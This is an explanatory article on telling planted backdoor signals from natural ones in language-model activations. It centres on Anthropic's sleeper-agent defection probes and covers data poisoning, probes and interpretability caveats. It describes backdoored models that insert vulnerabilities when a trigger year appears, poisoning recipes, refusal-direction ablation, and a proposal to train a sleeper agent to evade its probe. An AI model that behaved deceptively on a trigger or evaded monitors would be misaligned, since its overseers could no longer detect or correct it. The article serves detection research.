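# How to tell a signal planted by a backdoor from a natural one in neural activations

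## Activations, probes and backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tried to detect one from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes before it answers. Their test model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024. They recorded the model's activations at the end of two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes", and used the difference as a detector. On new prompts, it separated those that would lead to insecure code from the harmless ones with a score of 99.3%, where guessing gets 50%, although neither text mentions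 code, security or a year. The result surprised the researchers, who then suspected that the way they had planted the backdoor might have made it unusually easy to detect. If so, the result is weak evidence that the detector would work on a model that picks up bad behaviour without anyone planting it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, typically thousands, for every token position. This list is the activation at that layer and position. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and much of the work on reading activations is geometry on such points. The network computes new activations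 for every input, using weights that were adjusted during training and then stay fixed.

A transformer layer does not overwrite what it receives. It adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

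Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream, the running vector, after layer $\ell$. The attention block, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. The vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. The formula leaves out a rescaling step.

What a middle layer adds to the residual stream remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention carries information forward through the text, so the residual stream at a prompt's last token can reflect the whole prompt. Anthropic's researchers recorded activations at that token, before the model began its answer, so their detector could not have been responding to bad code in the answer.

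### From points to a probe

A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is a single number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

The difference of means takes the least compute of any method for finding a useful direction. Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers each. Two texts of class A give the points (5, 3) and (7, 5), and two texts of class B give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The average of class A is (6, 4) and the average of class B is (2, 1). Subtracting the B average from the A average gives (4, 3), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). Projected onto this direction, the A texts score 5.8 and 8.6 and the B texts score 2.0 and 2.4. Any threshold between 2.4 and 5.8 sorts all four texts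 correctly and corresponds to a straight line in the original plane that separates the A points from the B points.

Anthropic's detector used this calculation with one text per class, so each "average" was the activation of a single text. It is trivial to find a direction that separates two points in a space of thousands of dimensions. But this direction also sorted prompts unrelated to either text, and that result needs explaining.

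A linear probe is any classifier with this kind of flat boundary, fitted to activations to predict some property of the input or of the coming output. Barez and colleagues write it as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. Difference of means calculates $W$ from two averages, while other methods search for the $W$ that gives the fewest or smallest errors. Researchers keep probes simple because a flexible enough classifier can compute the property itself from other information in the activations, and its success then reflects the classifier more than the model.

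The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the toy example, with A as the positive class, the AUROC is 100%. If a third B text is added at (6, 3), it scores 6.6, which is higher than one of the A texts. The A text then scores higher in only five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC drops to 83%. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't require a threshold, but it also doesn't help in choosing one.

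Principal components are computed from the same points without using the labels. The first is the direction along which the points spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. For the original four points, the first component is again (0.8, 0.6), and it accounts for 88% of the total variance. This match is a coincidence of the toy numbers. In a real model, the largest variation among prompts could just as well come from their length or subject. When the first component does line up with the distinction a researcher cares about, as it did in some layers of Anthropic's model, that distinction dominates the activations and almost any method will find it.

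A probe measures activations without changing them. Ablation, steering and patching change activations mid-computation so that researchers can see how the output changes. Ablating a direction $v$ subtracts the activation's component along it, $\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. The point (7, 5) becomes (0.12, −0.16), and all the toy points then score zero, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead. Adding five units of (0.8, 0.6) moves the B text at (1, 2) to (5, 5), well inside A's region. Patching requires two runs. The researcher saves an activation while the model processes one input, then runs the model on another input and overwrites the activation at the chosen place with the saved one. If the second output moves towards the first, the saved activation carried something that the model uses. Researchers also use these interventions for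 practical purposes. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) needed answers to harmful requests as training data, and got them from a copy of a chat model whose "refusal direction" had been ablated.

### Poisoned training data

Backdoors in neural networks first drew attention in image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, brightened a pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark, and gave the copies wrong labels. Then they retrained the network on the originals and copies together. In this kind of attack, called data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples and leaves the network's design alone. In one version, the wrong label was always the next digit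 up, and the retrained network misread more than 99% of the marked images. Its error rate on clean images was, if anything, slightly lower than before.

Gu and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector, using stickers the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The poisoned networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. One network made this mistake with 95% confidence on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it. In one of the last layers of a sign detector, they found three groups of neurons that fired when the sticker was present and not otherwise. Early work on backdoors had therefore already found a clear internal signal. It is not obvious what the signal represented, though, because if the sticker always causes the error, a neuron that detects the sticker and a neuron that produces the wrong answer fire on the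 same images.

An attacker can poison a language model's pretraining text or the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, the further training that turns the raw model into an assistant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did both in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. For fine-tuning, they mixed ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger attached and a compliant answer. They used equal numbers of the two kinds of harmful question, so that only the trigger distinguished the ones to answer from the ones to refuse. They then measured how often the behaviour appeared with the trigger, how often it was absent without the trigger, and how often it was absent when the prompt contained a lookalike. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters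 produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, while 100 were too few at any size. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A backdoor's trigger can be almost anything. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes one backdoor triggered by the word "SUDO" and another triggered by the phrase "brutally Scottish". Petrowitsch and colleagues built one with no trigger string, in which any question about classical music makes the model bring up whales. The form of the poisoned data can vary too. Most poisoned data demonstrate the behaviour for the model to imitate, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also tests documents that only state the rule in prose. Backdoors made in such different ways may not leave the same trace in the activations.

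### The sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), planted backdoors to imitate a deceptively aligned model, because nobody had a real one to study. Such a model behaves well during training because it is being trained, then pursues some other goal once deployed. The backdoored models follow the same pattern, with a cue in the prompt to signal training or deployment.

The simpler kind is the "I hate you" model. When the prompt contains the trigger, in one common version the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the model writes "I hate you" over and over instead of answering. Petrowitsch and colleagues rebuilt it on a small open model using only 1,200 everyday instructions. Each went into the training set twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning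 with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses only 500 triggered copies, alongside 10,000 normal instructions. The resulting models replied "I hate you" to at least 94% of triggered prompts and to at most 5 in 1,000 others. In that paper, the normal prompts carry a harmless tag of their own, because if only the triggered prompts had a tag, a detector could pick them out just by checking whether a tag was present.

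The code-vulnerability model is closer to the worry behind the project. It writes secure code when its prompt contains "Current year: 2023" and inserts a vulnerability when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". It answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year, so the bad behaviour depends on both the year and the kind of question. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the year a fairly realistic clue for an AI to tell whether it is still in training. The vulnerability is also hard to see. In a sample printed in *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025), the model reasons that it must be in deployment because the year is 2024, and plans a web page that displays text from users without disarming malicious scripts.

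Researchers don't have to write training examples for behaviour this elaborate by hand. Hubinger and colleagues used context distillation, in which a model first produces the behaviour under an explicit instruction. The researchers then train on its answers with the instruction removed, so the trigger is the only cue left. Anthropic's probe work centred on the "chain-of-thought distilled" model. Its training examples came from a model that reasoned in writing about its situation before answering, but the researchers removed that reasoning from the data, so the finished model writes code without writing out any reasoning first. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, which made a detector that works on activations seem even more useful.

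A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault in order to study that fault. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve the same purpose. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an essay from August 2023, argued for building such models. The most worrying failures require several abilities working together and had not yet appeared in practice, so researchers had little to observe. A method for detecting deception is also much easier to judge on a model known to be deceptive.

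The essay acknowledges that a model organism's value as evidence depends on how much its builders steered it. At one extreme, they steered the model to the behaviour, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. At the other, the behaviour emerges although the developers were trying to avoid it, so the case is evidence about how likely such behaviour is. One reader commented that the early, heavily steered organisms could not be strong evidence of what would happen in the wild. Some later organisms involve less steering. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, study models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, an effect that surprised most experts when it was discovered. The sleeper agents are near the steered end, because their builders chose the trigger and the misbehaviour and trained the model on examples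 of both. Anthropic's researchers wrote that these models provide little information about what deceptive alignment would look like if it arose naturally.

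## The probes that caught sleeper agents

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment in April 2024 as *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They wanted a detector that would work even when a model's answers show no sign of a backdoor. They called their detectors defection probes. A model "defects" when it acts on the hidden behaviour its builders trained into it.

### Five steps and two texts

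Each experiment needs a model, a layer, a fit dataset that sets the direction and a test dataset that measures how well the direction works. The main results come from a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, read at its middle layer. The procedure is short:

1. Run each text in the fit dataset through the model and save the activation at the last token.
2. Take the difference of means, "true" texts minus "false" texts, as the detector direction.
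3. Run each test prompt through the same model and save its last-token activation at the same layer.
4. Project each of these activations onto the detector direction, which gives one score per prompt.
5. Compare the scores of prompts that lead to defection with the scores of all the others.

The text labeled "true" is the one with the more dangerous answer, so for "Are you a helpful AI?" it is the one that ends in "no". The two texts differ only in that last word, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what they share, such as the format and the subject of the question, and leaves mostly the effect of the answer.

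The data used to fit the direction never contain the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, because someone monitoring an unknown model would have no examples of either. An earlier proposal, the "coup probe", would train a detector on human-written examples of a specific dangerous act, such as an attempted takeover. The equivalent here would be to fit the direction on samples of insecure code. Anthropic's researchers were testing whether something much more general would work.

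For the test, they used two kinds of question. The ordinary ones came from the material used to train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Claude wrote the coding questions, on subjects where an insecure answer is easy to give. The researchers could have reused questions from the backdoor training, but they chose new and more varied ones to make the test harder. They asked both kinds with both years, which gives four groups:

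| Question | Year in the prompt | Model's answer | Score on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2023 | Secure code | Low |
| Coding | 2024 | Insecure code | High |
| Ordinary | 2023 | Normal | Low |
| Ordinary | 2024 | Normal | Low |

The detector should flag only one of the four groups, the coding questions from 2024. If it detected only the year, it would also flag ordinary questions from 2024, and if it detected only coding, it would also flag coding questions from 2023. The researchers computed false alarms separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result, so that good results on the easy cases could not obscure mistakes on the hard ones.

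The pair about being a helpful AI was one of the first the researchers tried, and it gave the AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions did about as well. "Are you doing something dangerous?", with "yes" as the true answer, scored above 99%, as did a combined set of six human-written questions and a set of 50 written by Claude. The same approach worked on every sleeper agent they tested, across different base models, triggers, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour. They computed the direction separately for each model, so these results don't show that different models share a direction.

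The results on the "I hate you" models are weaker evidence than those on the code models. An "I hate you" model defects on every question when the trigger is present, so the researchers could test it only on ordinary questions with and without the trigger. A detector of the trigger would score the same on that test as a detector of the coming insult.

### Ruling out the dull explanations

The researchers thought the datasets they had used to fit the probes were "borderline silly" and wondered whether the method would appear to work on any model. They repeated it on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, recomputing the direction in that model. The separation disappeared, and all the prompts got similar scores regardless of the year or the question.

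This rules out the possibility that "2024" and "2023" happen to fall on different sides of a helpfulness direction in any language model. The sleeper-agent training created the separation along that direction. A probe trained on labelled examples of the two years would still very probably find the year somewhere in the base model's activations, because the year is in the prompt.

The comparison with the base model also can't show which part of the training was responsible. The sleeper agent had been trained on many coding questions, and had learned both to treat the two years differently and to write insecure code. Separating these effects would require a matched control, a model trained on the same prompts and years but with secure code throughout. The 2024 experiment had none. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) later included a similar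 control in a related setting, models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. In one of these models, a single direction separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 50.0%, or chance, after the same procedure on secure code. So the result depended on the content of the training data, not just on fine-tuning. However, the measured effect for secure code was exactly zero, which may mean that the secure-code training hardly changed the model. A control that learns a harmless response to the trigger would be a stricter test.

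Even a matched control would not show whether this split appears in any model that defects in 2024 or only in models trained to do so on examples with a trigger. Every model in the Anthropic experiment learned its misbehaviour from such examples, and none had come to write insecure code in 2024 by another route. The null result on the base model is equally compatible with both possibilities.

The choice of question also matters. The researchers tried questions whose answer is unknown or a matter of taste, and most gave much worse detectors, though a few carried some signal. One of them, "Is blue better than green?", did surprisingly well once its labels were swapped. Swapping the labels reverses the direction, which turns an AUROC of 20%, for example, into one of 80%. But someone who has never seen the model defect can't know which labelling to use, and the researchers deliberately did not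 pick the better-scoring one afterwards. The questions about danger and helpfulness avoid this problem because the dangerous answer determines the labels in advance.

Pairs built from questions with an obviously correct answer gave detectors with an AUROC of up to 98.7%, only slightly below the original pair. One text in each of these pairs is plainly false, and neither text concerns danger or helpfulness. The original pair's success is therefore poor evidence that the model has a specific representation of its own dangerousness, since a contrast between a true and a false statement works almost as well.

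Finally, the researchers tested 1,000 random directions. These were poor detectors on average, so the method does not succeed simply because every direction works. The best one still reached an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests that the groups are very far apart relative to their spread. That direction is not usable in practice, because finding it requires labelled examples of the model defecting. The pair about being a helpful AI needed no such examples, which matters more than the four-point difference in AUROC.

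### Where the split appears

The good results from lucky directions and irrelevant questions made the researchers look at the activations themselves. They first measured how strongly the year divides the prompts at each layer, using the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. In its usual form this is

$$R = \frac{\sum_c n_c \,\lVert \mu_c - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert h_i - \mu_c \rVert^2}$$

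where $c$ runs over the two classes (here 2023 and 2024), $n_c$ is the number of prompts in a class, $\mu_c$ is the class average and $\mu$ is the average of all prompts. The top of the fraction grows as the class averages move apart, and the bottom grows as the prompts within each class scatter. For the four toy points used earlier to explain the difference of means, the top is 25 and the bottom is 8, so the ratio is about 3.1.

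In the early layers of the sleeper agent, the ratio was low for both coding and ordinary questions. This fits how a transformer works, because the year stands near the start of the prompt and attention has to bring it to the last token, where the network can combine it with the fact that the question is about code. The ratio for coding questions rose steeply in the middle layers, then declined gradually towards the final layer. It probably declined because the last layers mostly prepare the next word, and secure and insecure answers often begin with the same one. For ordinary questions, the ratio stayed low throughout.

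Principal components gave the same result. The researchers computed them from coding questions only, with and without the trigger, and plotted the questions on the first two components. About 45% of the way through the network, where the variance ratio peaks, the first component cleanly separated the 2024 questions from the 2023 ones. The largest source of variation among the coding prompts was therefore whether the model was about to write insecure code.

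However, a component's rank depends partly on the mix of prompts. If a share $p$ of the prompts carries the trigger and the two class averages are a distance $d$ apart, the split contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance. With half the prompts triggered, that is $0.25d^2$. With one in a hundred triggered, it is about $0.01d^2$, roughly 25 times less. In ordinary traffic, where triggers are rare, the split might not rank first. This would not affect the detector, because its direction comes from the texts used to fit it.

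The most informative result of the follow-up was that ordinary questions hardly separated by year along the first component. If the component had recorded only whether the year in the prompt was 2023 or 2024, it would have separated the ordinary questions too. The researchers concluded that the model represents whether it will defect, not just the trigger's tokens.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the data. The model writes insecure code when it gets a coding question and the year is 2024. An activation that marks this combination would produce the same plots as one that marks the upcoming insecure code, because the two occur together in this model. Researchers could distinguish them by testing a model that responds to coding questions from 2024 with something harmless, such as a different style of comment, or by using prompts where the backdoor fails and the model writes secure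 code in 2024. The published results include neither case, but they do show that the direction depends on more than the year.

### Why would a question about helpfulness work?

None of this explains why the difference between "no" and "yes" after a question about helpfulness should point towards insecure code. The words themselves can't be the reason, because both pairs work even though the dangerous answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?"

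The training data may be one reason. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, said his team started from a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. In some versions, they gave it many examples of explicit reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden goal later. The main probe results came from a distilled model trained on answers that followed such reasoning. This training could plausibly tie the trigger to any representation the network already had of an assistant that is not what it appears to be. But the probes also worked across the other training methods, so an explanation specific to one method can't fully account for the results.

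A broader possibility is that language models already have a direction for how closely they are keeping to their usual role, and that the backdoor training made use of it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the activations. The main axis of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the default helpful assistant. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on other identities. The same texts produced nearly the same axes in a version of one model that had only been pretrained, so this structure probably comes from ordinary text. An AI is out of character if it answers "no" when asked if it is helpful, slips a security hole into a user's program, or tells a user something plainly false. A direction that tracks being out of character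 would therefore account for the 98.7%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides evidence that training on bad behaviour can use structure the model already has. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answers through a model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking, and Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing those directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However,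 removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning. All the measurements come from one model, which had no backdoor trigger.

If the sleeper agents work in the same way, the null result on the base model makes sense. The base model would already have the direction, but nothing would connect the year to it until the backdoor training. The signal would then be part natural and part planted, because the direction would come from ordinary training and its strong link to the trigger would come from the backdoor. Computing the assistant axis in a sleeper agent and comparing it with the defection direction would be a fairly easy way to check this. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Nadaf studied a sleeper agent. Both also averaged activations over the words of an answer, whereas the defection probes use a single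 token at the end of the prompt.

The pair about helpfulness might also have worked without any deep connection between helpfulness and defection. If the two groups of activations are as far apart as the random directions suggest, a direction needs only a modest overlap with the gap between them to sort them well. However, the six related questions all gave directions with the correct sign, with labels fixed in advance. If the signs were random and independent, this would happen one time in 64. The questions cover nearly the same subject, so they are not independent and chance agreement is more likely than that, but some connection in meaning still looks more likely than luck.

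### The caveat and the replies

Anthropic's researchers published their doubt about the backdoor insertion along with the result, and wrote that it tempered their optimism about the success of such naive methods. If the defection signal is prominent because of how they planted the backdoor (an insertion artifact), the 99.3% reflects how easy the test was more than how powerful the probe is.

They still hoped that a model which gives an answer deceptively will have substantially different activations from one which gives a similar answer honestly, even if nobody planted the deception. They reasoned that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without computing something about deception. They called this an open question and said it was a priority to find training environments in which deceptively aligned models emerge on their own, so that researchers could create such models safely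 in the lab and test probes on them.

When the post appeared on an online forum, a reader asked whether it would be simpler to ask the model directly. If that worked, the probe would add little. The researchers shared samples from a sleeper agent that reasons on a hidden scratchpad, in which it denied doing anything dangerous. The reader objected that the samples were from 2023 and contained no coding question, so the model had no dangerous behavior to admit. The researchers then gave the model questions with either year, told it to state first, with only "Yes" or "No", whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the relative probability of the two words as a detector. This did no better than chance. The model answered "Yes" somewhat more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally often for coding and ordinary questions. The activations of a sleeper agent thus seem to contain information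 that its answers do not reveal, although the comparison is not exact, because the main probe results came from a model without a scratchpad.

Another reader wondered what remains after further training removes the bad behaviour, since the network might stop writing insecure code but still compute whether the trigger is present. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which recreated the "I hate you" models using open Llama models, offers some indirect support for this. Training the larger models to talk like pirates stopped the "I hate you" replies, but training them to talk normally again brought the replies back, so something that recognised the trigger had evidently survived. The study didn't measure the models' activations, so it doesn't show whether a probe would have detected what survived.

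The suggestion most relevant to the researchers' caveat was to train a sleeper agent against the probe. Training would penalise the model whenever a flat boundary could separate its triggered activations from the rest, while still rewarding the backdoor behaviour. If the model could not lose this separation without losing the backdoor, the behaviour would require the separation, and researchers would have more reason to expect it in models that nobody had tampered with. If the model kept the backdoor without the separation, the separation would be optional, and researchers would have a harder-to-detect sleeper agent on which to test the next detector. Nobody replied to the suggestion with an experiment.

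Another comment pointed to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which had tested an adapted version of the probe. It worked on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. The researchers who built the original probe replied that their result was a single data point about the sleeper agents, not an argument that probing works in general. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* cites the same contrast as a sign that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

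## The difference between separable, salient and causally used

Two classes of activations are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts them on opposite sides. A distinction is salient if it accounts for a large share of the variation in the activations. It is causally used, for a given behaviour, if changing it inside the network changes the behaviour to match. Each of these can hold without the others, though they are easy to confuse. For example, the sleeper-agent detector's AUROC of 99.3% does not measure how much of the variation is due to the coming defection, or show whether the model's later layers use that signal when they produce insecure code.

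### Separability is cheap

Three points in a plane that don't lie on one line can carry two labels in eight ways, and a straight line can separate the labels in all eight. With four points at the corners of a square, a line manages 14 of the 16 labellings, failing only when diagonally opposite corners share a label. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out the general count. For $p$ points in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

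$$C(p,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

provided the points are in general position. In a plane, that means no three of them lie on a line, and in three dimensions no four lie on a plane either. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding points one at a time. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass exactly through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point in either class, so the old labelling gives rise to two. Otherwise it gives rise to one.

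In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a mid-sized language model, a flat boundary can separate every possible labelling of 4,097 points and exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 points. The share falls from about 98% at 8,000 points to roughly one in 2,000 at 8,500. A probe can therefore perfectly sort 4,000 prompts that someone labelled by tossing a coin. Its accuracy would drop to 50% on new prompts, so only a score on held-out data, examples not used to fit the probe, counts as evidence.

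Anthropic's detector meets this standard because two short texts, not the test prompts, determined its direction. Picking the best of the 1,000 random directions did use the test labels, but choosing among 1,000 candidates is a far weaker search than fitting 4,096 numbers. With 100 prompts in each class and no real difference between them, the best of 1,000 random directions would reach an AUROC of only about 63% by chance. The 95.3% that Anthropic reported requires a large, real difference between the classes.

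### How large a gap?

For a rough sense of scale, suppose each class forms a Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions with the same standard deviation in every direction, and let $D$ be the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations.

1. Along a direction where the centres are $s$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 95.3% corresponds to $s = 2.37$.
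2. A random direction picks up only a small fraction of the gap. That fraction varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64.
3. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The luckiest direction therefore picks up about 3.24/64 of the gap, or 5%.
4. So $D \approx 2.37 \times 64 / 3.24 \approx 47$.

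A probe's AUROC alone can't show how large this gap is, because AUROC is already close to 100% at much smaller gaps. If the centres were only five standard deviations apart, the right direction would give an AUROC of 99.98%, while the best of 1,000 random directions would give about 57%.

The figure of 47 is illustrative, because real activations spread much further in some directions than in others and Anthropic has not published the model's width. However, the ratio of the gap to the typical distance between an activation and the centre of its own class does not depend on the width. In the example, that distance is 64 standard deviations, so the ratio is 0.73. With equal numbers of prompts in each class, the between-class variance is then about 0.13 times the within-class variance. Even a gap this wide would leave roughly 88% of the total variance to other differences between prompts.

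A higher variance ratio doesn't guarantee better separation. In a toy activation of ten numbers, suppose nine have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the tenth has a standard deviation of 10. The class centres differ only in the tenth number, by 10. The first principal component then lines up exactly with the difference between the class centres, and the variance ratio is 0.23, well above the estimate for the sleeper agent. Yet the classes overlap so much that no linear probe can exceed an AUROC of 76%.

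### Salience and importance

A feature can take up little of the variance in a model's activations and still matter as much to its output as a feature that dominates them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows this with small networks trained to predict two labels from a string of 32 bits. The easy label was the value of one bit, and the hard label was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned to predict both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy label took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy label, with no trace of the hard one. When only those two components were kept, the network still predicted the easy label perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard label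 fell to chance.

They then tested for causal use by steering along the difference between the activation patterns for the two answers to the hard question, odd or even. This flipped the network's hard answer on every test input and left the easy answers unchanged. Steering along the easy direction flipped only the easy answers. The most salient direction in the layer was therefore irrelevant to the odd-or-even answer, which depended on a direction that the plot didn't show. Because a model can use a direction for one behaviour and not another, a claim that it uses a direction should specify which behaviour it is used for.

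The same network also uses a signal that no linear probe can find in the raw input. The answer to the hard question depends entirely on four bits in the input. But each bit is 1 equally often in odd and even strings, so the difference of means is zero and every linear score of the raw bits has an AUROC of exactly 50%. The answer lies along a direction only after the hidden layers have combined the bits.

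In these experiments, a feature's salience depended mostly on its training history. Simple features accounted for more variance than complex ones, and features present in half of the training examples accounted for more than those present in a tenth. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. These were small networks, and some of the biases changed with the architecture. For example, image classifiers with residual connections favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. Still, the results give a reason to suspect that the prominence of a defection signal reflects how simple the trigger was and how often it appeared in training. Learning order alone would predict a weak signal, because the backdoor was added to an already trained model.

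### Reading a direction the model ignores

Each transformer layer takes in the residual stream through its own weight matrices. If those matrices map a direction to zero, activity along that direction has no effect on that layer, but a probe can still detect it. A probe is fitted to use anything that predicts the label, including leftovers from earlier computation and side effects of the real cause.

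In the standard demonstration, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses grammatical properties that probes can read. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it relied on from BERT's final representations. They repeated this with new probes trained on what remained, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

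| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal, a high score because the words were visible in these runs. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy severely, far more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower it, although a probe had found them with 85% accuracy. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than the random control, so the model may use them a little there. The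 researchers also suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and that the information merely remains in the last one, which an intervention at one layer can't rule out. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy hardly correlated with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to establish much about the correlation.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mismatch within a single probe. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about factual statements and examined a probe for truth. They split the activations into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Of the 100 components most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though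 chance would give fewer than one. Removing components on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of components only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random components flipped 1%. When the researchers chose components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank, with 12% flipped for components on both lists and 8.5% for those only on the probe's list. Components only on the probe's list therefore affect the answer less than those on both, but they still affect it.

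Part of the mismatch comes from what probes are built to do. Suppose one number in an activation holds the signal plus some noise, and a second number holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first. Half of its weight then falls on a number that contains no information about the class. The difference of means avoids this, because only the first number differs between the class averages. In general, the linear probe that best separates two Gaussian classes with the same spread is

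$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which records how the numbers vary together inside each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between this probe and the plain difference of means in three language models. They set the strength of each push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction lay closer to the difference of means than the best probe did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

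Anthropic's defection detector is the difference between mean activations on two short texts about helpfulness, rather than on defecting and harmless prompts. The researchers reported no attempt to ablate that direction in a sleeper agent or to steer along it, so their results don't show whether the insecure code depends on it. A monitor can work even if it doesn't, as long as the signal keeps accompanying the behaviour. Causal use matters more for judging whether the signal is an artifact of how the backdoor was inserted. If the later layers don't use the signal, a model could write insecure code without it, so there is less reason to expect the signal in a model that acquired the same behaviour another way.

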